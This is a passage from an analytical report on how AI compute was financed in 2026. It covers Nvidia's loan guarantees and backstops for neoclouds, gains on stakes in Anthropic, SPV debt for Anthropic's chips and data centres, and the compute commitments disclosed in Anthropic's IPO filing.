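This happened to telecom equipment makers around 2000. Lucent, a large US manufacturer, had promised about $8 billion in vendor financing, in which a supplier uses its own money or credit to help customers buy its products. Many borrowers were start-ups building internet networks. One of them, Winstar, had a credit line of up to $2 billion from Lucent and went bankrupt in 2001. Lucent lost the loans and the future orders. Its revenue fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002, partly because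 it also spun off some divisions.

Nvidia has promised more relative to its sales than Lucent did. Lucent's promises came to just over a fifth of its peak annual revenue. Nolan reports that Nvidia has pledged $170 billion of its credit to help AI companies and neoclouds get financing, which is more than 40% of its annualized revenue over the last three quarters. Nvidia can afford much larger losses, though. Its operating income in the six months to July was $117 billion, whereas Lucent had little cash to spare. The telecom companies had also laid a lot of fibre that went unused for years, while AI companies in 2026 were still waiting for chips.

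### Profits from Anthropic's rising share price

When Anthropic's shares rise in value, Amazon and Alphabet report the increase as profit, even if they sell none of their shares. US accounting rules generally require a company to revalue such a stake when similar shares sell at a new price. A small sale can therefore produce a large gain. For example, a cloud company that owns 10% of a lab valued at $400 billion has a stake worth $40 billion. If new investors then pay $20 billion for new shares at twice the old price, the stake is worth $80 billion. The cloud company reports a gain of $40 billion, although only $20 billion changed hands and all of it went to the lab.

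Baker calculates that roughly half of Amazon's income in the first nine months of 2026 came from the rising value of its Anthropic stake. Alphabet's gains on shares, mainly in Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, came to $77 billion, about a third of a year's earnings. Investors often judge a share by dividing its price by the company's yearly earnings per share. Without the gains, Baker says, this ratio would rise from 21 to nearly 40 for Amazon and from about 15 to 20 for Alphabet. Taking a third off Alphabet's earnings would raise its ratio to about 22, so Baker's estimate of 20 may be low.

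Nvidia benefits in the same way. It recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares in the six months to July, about 17% of its profit before tax.

Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia record these gains separately from sales, so the gains do not inflate their reported revenue. The gains bring in no cash until a company sells its stake, so they cannot pay for a data centre before then, though they may make it easier to borrow. Baker's point is about share prices. An investor who treats the gains as ordinary profit will pay too much for these companies' shares, and now that Anthropic is publicly traded, a fall in its share price would reduce their reported profits.

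### How much of the money comes from suppliers

The usual reply is that suppliers provide only a small part of the money. Huang said in September 2026 that Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back" (quoted by Francis). The available figures broadly support this, although some are larger than "a little bit" suggests.

| Case | Supplier money | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
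| CoreWeave, 2026 | $2 billion from Nvidia | $30–35 billion of planned capital expenditure | about 6% |
| Anthropic's round of May 2026 | $15 billion from large cloud companies | $65 billion raised | 23% |
| Anthropic's share sales of November 2026 | $26.0 billion from seven suppliers | about $118 billion raised | 22% |
| Nvidia, six months to July 2026 | $42.4 billion of share purchases | $177.8 billion of revenue | 24% |

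The CoreWeave figure uses the company's February forecast of its 2026 spending. CoreWeave spent less than half as much in 2025, so the same $2 billion would have covered about a seventh of that year's total. The figure also leaves out the $6.3 billion backstop, which may do more than the shares to help CoreWeave borrow.

The Nvidia figure is closer to an upper limit on what its share purchases directly paid for in those months, because it assumes that every company Nvidia invested in was a customer and immediately spent all the money on Nvidia's products. But it too leaves out guarantees and promises to rent capacity.

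Huang's remark does little to answer critics such as Baker, who worry about the money that follows the supplier's. In a hypothetical case, Nvidia buys $2 billion of a neocloud's shares, banks lend the neocloud $8 billion because they trust Nvidia's backing, and the neocloud spends all $10 billion on chips. Nvidia has supplied only 20% of the money, but the purchase might not have happened without its investment. A low supplier share therefore doesn't show that the rest of the money would have come without the supplier.

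Money from other investors may not come from users either. A pension fund that buys Anthropic shares is betting on future demand, as Amazon is. The strongest evidence that customers are funding Anthropic's compute is its revenue, which was about twice its compute bill in the second quarter of 2026. By Mowshowitz's estimate of its cash, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of investors' money before its IPO and had paid for the rest of its spending with income from customers. These figures are hard to reconcile with Baker's claim that much of Anthropic's computing money comes from Amazon and Alphabet. His claim may become more accurate, because Anthropic's promised purchases are far larger than its current bills.

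OpenAI's case is weaker because the average annual value of its Oracle contract alone is more than four times its 2025 revenue. The case for smaller start-ups is probably weaker still. An investor told Nolan that Nvidia had supplied compute to young companies that would not otherwise have had access to it.

Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments and Jan Frederik Slijkerman of the bank ING, both quoted in DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026), accept that the companies depend on one another but doubt that this threatens the whole industry. Both point to the financial strength of Nvidia and the hyperscalers. Tan worries more about interest rates, because AI companies expect most of their profits many years from now and higher rates make distant profits worth less today. Financial strength would help Nvidia survive a fall in demand, but it does not show how much of the present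 demand is real.

### Mapping the links

Francis says that the deals on the map were chosen because they are circular, so the map can't show what share of all AI deals are circular. Cen and colleagues collected a broader set of deals. They started with 36 model developers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, and searched Google month by month from November 2022 to October 2026 for news of their partnerships, investments and other deals. They used a language model to read each page twice and record who was linked to whom, how and in which direction. After merging duplicate names and removing rarely mentioned organisations, they had a network of 4,520 members and 37,472 links.

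The researchers checked 50 records by hand and found 45 correct in every detail. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and one wrongly listed a finished deal as a proposal. Coverage is a bigger weakness, because the searches were in English, left out paywalled databases and centred on model developers. About 80% of the links rest on a single document.

Google has the most links, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most active tenth of organisations account for about 80% of all links, and this concentration has grown since late 2023 even as more organisations have joined. The concentration index for compute and hardware is 540 when converted to the usual 10,000-point scale, far below Akimitsu's scores for high-bandwidth memory and packaging. The two studies are compatible because Cen and colleagues count links and Akimitsu measures market shares.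 TSMC's contract with Nvidia counts as one link regardless of its dollar value.

The map shows that investment and supply often go together for long periods. It links Microsoft and OpenAI by investment in all 48 months and by supply in 39, and Google and Anthropic by investment in 40 months and by supply in 34. Some loops run through several companies. Microsoft invested in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that helped found the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft. Even ASML, which does not sell to labs, led a funding round for the French lab Mistral in 2025 and received about 11% of its shares.

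Nvidia's relationships with Meta and Amazon, among its most durable, are based on chip sales rather than financing. Both companies pay for chips mainly with money from advertising, shopping and cloud services. The dataset does not total the sums involved, so it shows where the loops are but not how much of the industry's money passes through them.

### Telling supplier-funded demand from customer demand

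IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026) argues that circular deals make it harder to separate independent demand from demand that the industry finances itself, though they do not make demand fictitious. The most useful evidence would be a breakdown of Nvidia's sales between customers that have received its shares, loans or guarantees and those that have not. Nvidia publishes a rougher split by customer type. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, and AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses for $47.5 billion.

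Hyperscalers therefore still provided 56% of that revenue, which favours the reply, but the growth figures favour the critics. Sales to the other group had almost tripled in a year and, by calculation, accounted for more than half of the growth in data-centre revenue. This group includes the neoclouds that Nvidia supports but also many firms that it does not, so the split only partly answers the question.

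Payment times are another clue, because a supplier that gives its customers longer to pay is lending them money. At the end of April 2026, customers owed Nvidia $40.7 billion, equal to about 45 days of sales. By late July they owed $63.1 billion, or about 60 days. This rise covers only one quarter, and it could mean that Nvidia shipped more of its products late in the period. Several quarters of slower payment would be more worrying.

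Prices and use of existing chips would be better evidence of demand from users. If rents for older accelerators stay steady as new ones arrive, someone is still paying to use them. Large payments by Nvidia for CoreWeave's unsold capacity would be direct evidence of too little demand.

In November 2026, a change of chief executive briefly seemed likely to test how much demand for Nvidia's chips depended on its financing of customers. Huang resigned on November 12 and returned on November 23. On the day he left, Gioino (2026) reported in *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* that neoclouds had the most to lose. Baker predicted that demand for Nvidia's chips would fall sharply under a chief executive less willing to finance customers. On November 17 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, up from $115.8 billion. That quarter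 has an extra week, so forecast revenue per week was only about 4% higher, compared with 20% growth the quarter before.

The forecast and the jump of more than 30% in Nvidia's share price on Huang's return are weak evidence for or against Baker's prediction, because customers had placed many of the orders long before and investors valued Huang for more than his financing deals. Nolan argues that a real withdrawal of support would show first at neoclouds that rent to customers without investment-grade credit, since these neoclouds might be unable to pay for their chips without a backstop.

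## 2026: borrowed money and supplier guarantees pay for data centres

In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans for the chips and buildings. Companies created for the purpose, rather than Anthropic, borrowed the money, and two of Anthropic's suppliers, Broadcom and Google, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

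### Why lenders will finance a young lab

Lenders earn only interest however large a lab grows, and they can lose everything they lent if it fails. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds (which lend investors' money directly to companies) therefore look for predictable payments. A lab with a short history can't offer much certainty of payment on its own.

A long lease helps because it fixes the size and timing of the lab's payments for years ahead. Collateral protects the lender if the lab breaks the lease, since the lender can sell the chips or building or rent them to someone else. Chips lose value much sooner than buildings, so loans for chips have to be repaid faster.

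The lender also wants to keep the lease and the collateral separate from everyone's other business. The usual tool is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created only to borrow the money, buy the asset and rent it out. Its lenders have to assess only one lease and one set of assets, and a guarantor can see exactly what it might have to pay and when.

The remaining risk is that the lab stops paying when nobody else wants its chips. A backstop moves part of that risk to a stronger company, which usually agrees because the deal helps it sell more of its products. The prices of credit default swaps, which insure against a company's default, show roughly how much difference this makes. Insuring Nvidia's debt cost a record 0.82% of the insured amount per year in July 2026, according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026). The same insurance for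 CoreWeave, the neocloud that Nvidia supplies and partly owns, cost 13.3% in late November. The dates differ, but a lender that can rely on Nvidia's credit clearly takes much less risk than one that has only CoreWeave's.

### Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips

The larger part of Anthropic's financing is $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, in line with the earlier working figure of about $35 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and a group of global banks. An SPV called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent pays the interest and repays the loans.

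The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment they could seize. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

The loans come in three tranches, which are groups of lenders with different claims on the SPV's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
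|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and the B lenders get whatever is left. If the proceeds don't cover the A1 and A2 loans, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

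The next table shows three hypothetical sales, assuming Anthropic defaults while the SPV owes the full $34.5 billion. It excludes interest and sale costs.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

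The B lenders absorb the first 13% of any loss in the racks' value, and Broadcom absorbs nearly all the rest. Actual losses would probably be smaller than the table shows, because Anthropic starts paying before the last racks arrive and its payments steadily reduce the debt.

A2 lenders accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B lenders do, a difference of $660 million a year on $24 billion of debt before repayments reduce it. Epoch AI treats this gap as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because A2 lenders also have first claim on the money and would have accepted a lower rate for that reason alone.

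This bound assumes that lenders would have supplied the same $24 billion without Broadcom's backstop, but at a higher interest rate. They did lend $4.5 billion on those terms, but they might not have lent another $24 billion. If they had refused, Anthropic would have had to find the money elsewhere or do without most of the racks, so the backstop would be worth more to it than the saving in interest.

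### Google's support for the rent

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build sites for the TPU racks, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of computing equipment. The last column shows each site's debt divided by its capacity.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt | Debt per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 billion |
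| Abernathy | joint venture with Fluidstack | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 billion |

The average debt is about three-quarters of the $14 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates buildings, power and cooling cost, so the developers probably have to put in a good deal of their own money. Several of them, including TeraWulf, began as bitcoin miners and already had large power connections, which can take years to get. Using several developers also let Anthropic start work on all five sites without waiting for one company to build them in turn.

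Anthropic pays Fluidstack, a neocloud, for space in the finished buildings. Fluidstack pays rent to the project company, which pays the lenders. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this promise, TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire some of its shares.

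Google's support at Lake Mariner begins for each building only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders get on the chips, even though Fluidstack has signed for ten years. Epoch AI thinks the higher rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

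Google would lose in several ways if Anthropic failed, because it is also a large shareholder in Anthropic and sells it computing. But Google could use the buildings for its own TPUs. Broadcom has no comparable need for a gigawatt of TPUs and would have to find a tenant or buyer for them, most obviously Google.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio

Nvidia signed a much larger guarantee in August 2026 for a campus that SB Energy is building on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy is a developer whose investors include SoftBank and OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to lease the campus for 20 years. Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion in connection with the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts. Nvidia (2026) also announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy. In exchange, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost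 exclusively.

Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* explains that hyperscalers can secure land, power and buildings on their own credit, while labs are growing faster than their credit records can support. Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At its recent gross margin of about 75%, it would make a gross profit of $110 billion to $150 billion per generation, more than the whole guarantee, and the campus could go through several generations in 20 years. The guarantee does not pay for the chips, so OpenAI or a partner will have to finance those separately.

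According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first try to rent the site to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, and OpenAI must repay Nvidia. That right to repayment may not be worth much if OpenAI is insolvent.

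Nvidia says its support covers defined portions of OpenAI's rent and power payments as well as a set value for the buildings. Dina compares the arrangement to a car lease in which someone guarantees the car's value at the end, but goes too far in concluding that Nvidia is backing the buildings and not the rent.

The guarantee also takes effect gradually, because SB Energy will build the campus in nine phases, with the first due in 2028, and Nvidia's obligation for each phase generally begins when that phase's lease does. The obligation then falls over the 20-year term. It ends early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating, according to Nvidia's quarterly report filed in August. In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the guarantee does not apply if a project stalls before its financing, land, power and computing equipment are under way, according to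 *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026).

SB Energy and its backers therefore bear the risk that the buildings are late or never finished. Nvidia announced its guarantee before the project had any loans. In a report carried by Euronext in August, Reuters said that SB Energy had not yet settled how to finance the campus, and that some of the money might come from SoftBank or a stock market listing.

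According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia had considered promising about $250 billion, but the figure had fallen below $120 billion by August 14, three days before the companies signed at $105 billion. Technopolis News credits Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, with the reduction.

### How much Nvidia has promised in total

Estimates of Nvidia's exposure differ mainly because they count different promises. The August filing lists four kinds.

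| Promise | Maximum | Nvidia pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio guarantee | $105.0 billion | OpenAI defaults and the site can't cover the loss |
| Guarantees of other data-centre leases | $3.5 billion | a neocloud defaults |
| Agreements to rent capacity from neoclouds | $36 billion | the neoclouds lack other customers |
| Data-centre leases it expects to pass on | $20 billion | nobody takes over the leases |
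| Total | $164.5 billion | |

The guarantees in the first two rows total $108.5 billion. That total rose to $118 billion by October, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under the guarantees by October 25.

The full $164.5 billion matches a count by The Information, which added more than $7 billion of investments in neoclouds to reach over $170 billion. Parekh (2026) reports that count in *Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*. The count is probably also the source of the $170 billion that Nolan described as pledged credit. If so, a small part of that sum is shares rather than credit.

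In August, Bank of America estimated Nvidia's guarantees at about $230 billion and its shareholdings at about $70 billion, according to *젠슨 황 떠난 엔비디아, 5000억달러 'AI 금융' 유지 전망* (황, 2026), a Korean article based partly on Reuters. The guarantee estimate is about twice what Nvidia disclosed and may include deals that Nvidia discussed but later reduced, such as the one in Ohio.

The agreements to rent capacity are backstops like the one Nvidia gave CoreWeave. If another customer offers a better price, the neocloud can take the capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to that customer, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. In some cases Nvidia also gets a share of the neocloud's revenue. Nvidia therefore bears most of the cost when demand is weak but gets only part of the benefit when demand is strong.

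In August Nvidia also announced partnerships with six financial firms that aim to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. *Nvidia turns to Wall Street giants to raise $500bn for AI infrastructure* (The National, 2026) names Blackstone and BlackRock, and the other four are Apollo, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Nvidia expects the firms to raise the money "over time, subject to definitive agreements".

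Huang said that Nvidia would guarantee no more than 25% of the $500 billion, or $125 billion. If the firms raised the full amount with the maximum guarantee, and Nvidia's other promises stayed the same, its promises would total nearly $300 billion.

Nvidia earned $64.9 billion after tax in the quarter to October, so the full $118 billion of guarantees is less than two quarters' profit, and any payments would probably be spread over many years. But Nvidia's own commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity also rose, from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July. It can cancel or reschedule some of these orders, but a fall in demand could leave it with unwanted parts at the same time as its customers called on the guarantees.

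### Huang's eleven days away

Huang's resignation on November 12, after a scandal over an affair, was an unplanned test of how much neoclouds depended on Nvidia's credit. Joe Kaiser, an investor in AI infrastructure, told Gioino that Blackstone would lend to a CoreWeave project because it had a written Nvidia backstop, which lowered both the risk and the interest rate. He said neoclouds would be in danger if lenders began to doubt the backstop. If Kaiser was right, neoclouds' shares and bonds should have fallen when Huang left and recovered when he returned on November 23.

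Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell about 9% and 16% on November 12. But Nebius issued a weak forecast for the year the same day, and CoreWeave's shares had jumped 25% the day before, so the resignation explains at most part of these falls.

The return is harder to fit with Kaiser's view. Nvidia's shares jumped that day, but CoreWeave's fell 13% the next day. JRJ's *“黄仁勋效应”救得了股价救不了债市* (2026) reports that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031, the annual return a buyer would earn if CoreWeave paid in full, passed 17%. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached 13.3% a year, more than double the price six months earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures in ifeng's *黄仁勋回归只是插曲* (2026). If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption in this market, that price would imply roughly a two-in-three chance of default within five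 years. The chance investors actually expect is lower, because part of the price compensates the insurer for taking the risk.

JRJ attributes the fall to fears that Huang would resume financing Nvidia's customers and that those customers would take on even more debt. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG, quoted by ifeng, called Huang's return a sideshow and blamed interest rates. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate in September for the first time in more than three years, and traders put the chance of another rise in December above 90%. Halpenny's explanation also fits Oracle, a large cloud supplier to OpenAI. The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default had more than doubled over the same six months.

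Neocloud credit had been weakening well before the resignation. On October 15, the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default hit a record, implying a 60% chance of default. Huang said the same day that CoreWeave needed no backstop and that its cost of capital was falling, according to *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* (Stanciuc, 2026). Parekh reports that CoreWeave's bonds yielded over 15% a week later, and that three neoclouds' shares had fallen by 15% to 20% in a week.

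Nvidia had also begun to pull back while Huang was still in charge. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that Nvidia paused some deals by the end of August and that Huang asked his staff for a way to judge whether guarantees for smaller companies were worth it. Huang had told his finance team that large cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia with more wafers and memory on order than it needed. In October he told neocloud chiefs to make their customers pay upfront. Nvidia's support was therefore not steady before November 12, which makes that period a poor baseline for the eleven days.

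Nvidia did not withdraw its credit during those days either. The guarantees it had signed were binding no matter who ran the company. 황 reports that, according to Reuters' sources, the six financial firms were still discussing the $500 billion plan with Nvidia and had heard nothing about stopping it. Erica Spear, a credit analyst at JPMorgan, expected existing contracts to stand but thought investors might take longer over new ones or ask for more compensation. Kress told analysts that Nvidia would look more closely at which companies it helped.

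The episode may have mattered more for unwritten promises. Nolan reports that Elon Musk said many of Nvidia's critical deals were "a handshake with Jensen" and that some would be lost without him. Such deals do not appear in filings, and eleven days was little time for them to collapse. *Jensen Huang is back* (Jacobides, 2026) argues that the boom depends less on who runs Nvidia than on who keeps the gains.

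A better test would compare interest rates on new neocloud loans with and without Nvidia's backing over several quarters. Share prices and the price of default insurance show what traders feared in November, but a large data-centre loan takes months to arrange, so few loans can have changed that quickly.

### Could borrowing become the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier compute in the near term. Much of the lending for Anthropic was arranged in early 2026, before its revenue jumped, so lenders were relying on growth that had not yet happened. By May its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times the level at the end of 2025, which should support larger loans. Epoch AI also expects later deals to become easier as payments arrive and lenders gain experience. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe their first deal as the start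 of a programme for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

The case is good evidence that lenders had the money but weaker evidence that they trusted the lab, because only the $4.5 billion of B notes, about 9% of the nearly $50 billion, had no supplier support. For the rest, lenders relied at least partly on Broadcom or Google.

The guarantors could therefore reach their limits before the lenders do. Broadcom promised up to $29 billion in support for a little over one gigawatt. On the same terms, 20 gigawatts would require more than $500 billion in promises. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its latest reported quarter. Its exposure would shrink as labs paid, and lenders might ask for less support later, but the full programme can't be funded just by repeating the first deal.

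Epoch AI's article appeared on August 12, before the Federal Reserve's rate increase and the worst of the fall in neocloud bonds. Its conclusion concerns frontier labs with strong suppliers behind them, so the fall does not directly contradict it, but labs also rent from neoclouds. The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project* reported that in late October Nvidia was in talks to guarantee billions of dollars of debt for a 460-megawatt data centre that the neocloud Nscale wants to develop for Anthropic. The companies had not signed, but Nscale was seeking the support of a company with stronger credit even though Anthropic was the intended user.

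Critics of the guarantees worry that a supplier may have to pay for a customer's default just as it loses sales. 황 describes this danger for Nvidia, and it also applies to Anthropic's suppliers. If Anthropic stopped paying for both its chips and its buildings, Broadcom would face a claim on the racks and Google could face one on the rent, while both lost a major customer. Broadcom also joined Google in buying Anthropic shares alongside the November IPO, and both companies' holdings would lose value.

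The losses would depend on why the lab failed. If Anthropic lost its customers to a rival, the rival would need more compute and might rent the same racks and buildings. The guarantors would then pay little, and the lenders might lose nothing. If demand for AI fell everywhere, many tenants would default together and the collateral would also lose value. The limits on each guarantee would cap the suppliers' losses, and the lenders would bear any losses above those limits.

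The evidence supports Epoch AI's view for the largest labs over the next year or two, as long as their revenue keeps growing and a few suppliers remain willing to provide guarantees. Neoclouds with financially weaker customers already face much tighter terms. Nandlall (2026), in *Nvidia, post-Huang*, expects any slowdown in Nvidia's guarantees to shift capacity towards hyperscalers and customers with longer contracts. Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley likewise expects more of the $500 billion to go to large cloud companies with stronger finances, which need Nvidia's help least.

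## 2026: Anthropic's stock market filing shows what the contracts cost

Lenders ask for guarantees because they doubt that a young lab can pay its bills. Until October 2026, outsiders could only estimate whether Anthropic could pay its bills, because private US companies do not have to publish their accounts. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) calls Anthropic the first company to go public whose main business is making frontier models.

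### Revenue, compute and cash

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later it spent 55%, because sales had grown much faster than the cost of the capacity it had booked in advance, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

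The table uses the quarterly figures in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter compute cost and operating loss are the nine-month totals minus the figures for the later quarters.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
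| Revenue per dollar of compute | about $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | –$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on two items, according to the amended filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic said this capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A lab that books too little compute in advance therefore has to rent the rest at higher prices, which helps explain why Anthropic has signed such long contracts.

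The net loss for the nine months was far larger, at $104 billion, but $94 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. These are investments that turn into shares, so when Anthropic's value rises, accounting rules require it to record that it owes the holders more, although no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

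Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of the year, because its suppliers own most of the machines. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) expects this to change, since Anthropic has begun to buy some chips itself and install them in data centres that other companies run.

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion from banks. In June PitchBook (2026), a firm that tracks private investment, wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) over its lifetime. The filing shows that Anthropic cannot have spent most of that capital, because it still had more than that amount in hand at the end of that month. PitchBook was probably right that Anthropic had generated no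 free cash flow over its lifetime, since the free cash flow of about $3.4 billion in early 2026 would not make up for 2025, when the operating loss was $8.1 billion.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments were $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing and $900.9 billion in its November 10 filing. Of the later total, $70.7 billion falls in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. Almost all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. The November 2 filing gave $69.8 billion and $447.5 billion for the first two periods.

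These dates imply that Anthropic's payments rise steeply after the first year, to about $381 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. From 2031 they fall to an average of about $30 billion a year. Anthropic will presumably sign new contracts by then, so the later figure is a poor forecast of its spending, but the higher payments before 2031 are already fixed in contracts.

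Some of the largest commitments bind Anthropic much more firmly than others. The amounts below are from the final prospectus, as reported by Bercea in *Anthropic IPO*, and the exit terms are from Zinner.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
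| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion | only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7.1 billion | after such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | about $37 billion at full capacity | on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

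If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that rents it Nvidia chips, are much less binding. At full capacity they would cost about $3.1 billion a month, more than the average minimum payments to the three cloud companies combined, but either side can cancel them after January and March 2027. Anthropic could then leave if demand falls, but SpaceX, which also makes AI models, could take the chips back for its own use even if Anthropic still needs them to meet strong demand.

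Tully counted seven large infrastructure contracts in the October filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that $441 billion of that (70%) was non-cancellable. The SpaceXAI contracts would account for most of the remaining $189 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this sum out of its table of obligations because the price depends partly on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it.

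Anthropic's commitments kept growing while it prepared to sell shares. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week, and its minimum to Microsoft rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion between early November and the final prospectus.

Suppliers cannot rely on the payment dates either, because Anthropic pays only as they deliver. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late, Sean reports.

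### Why customers can leave and Anthropic can't

Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers who pay for what they use. Most of the rest came from subscriptions, many of them monthly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many business contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

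Customers have good reason to want such terms. The best model for a task can change within months as new ones are released, and many companies use both Claude and OpenAI's models and move work between them. The large clouds sell models from several labs. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

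Compute suppliers have to order chips and find land and power years before a site opens, and their lenders insist on long leases. Anthropic therefore has to choose how much capacity to buy long before it knows what its sales will be. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that buying too little would send customers to competitors and buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. He said the company plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible.

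Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier. Even if all of that arrived within a year, it would cover only about a fifth of the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes for the same year.

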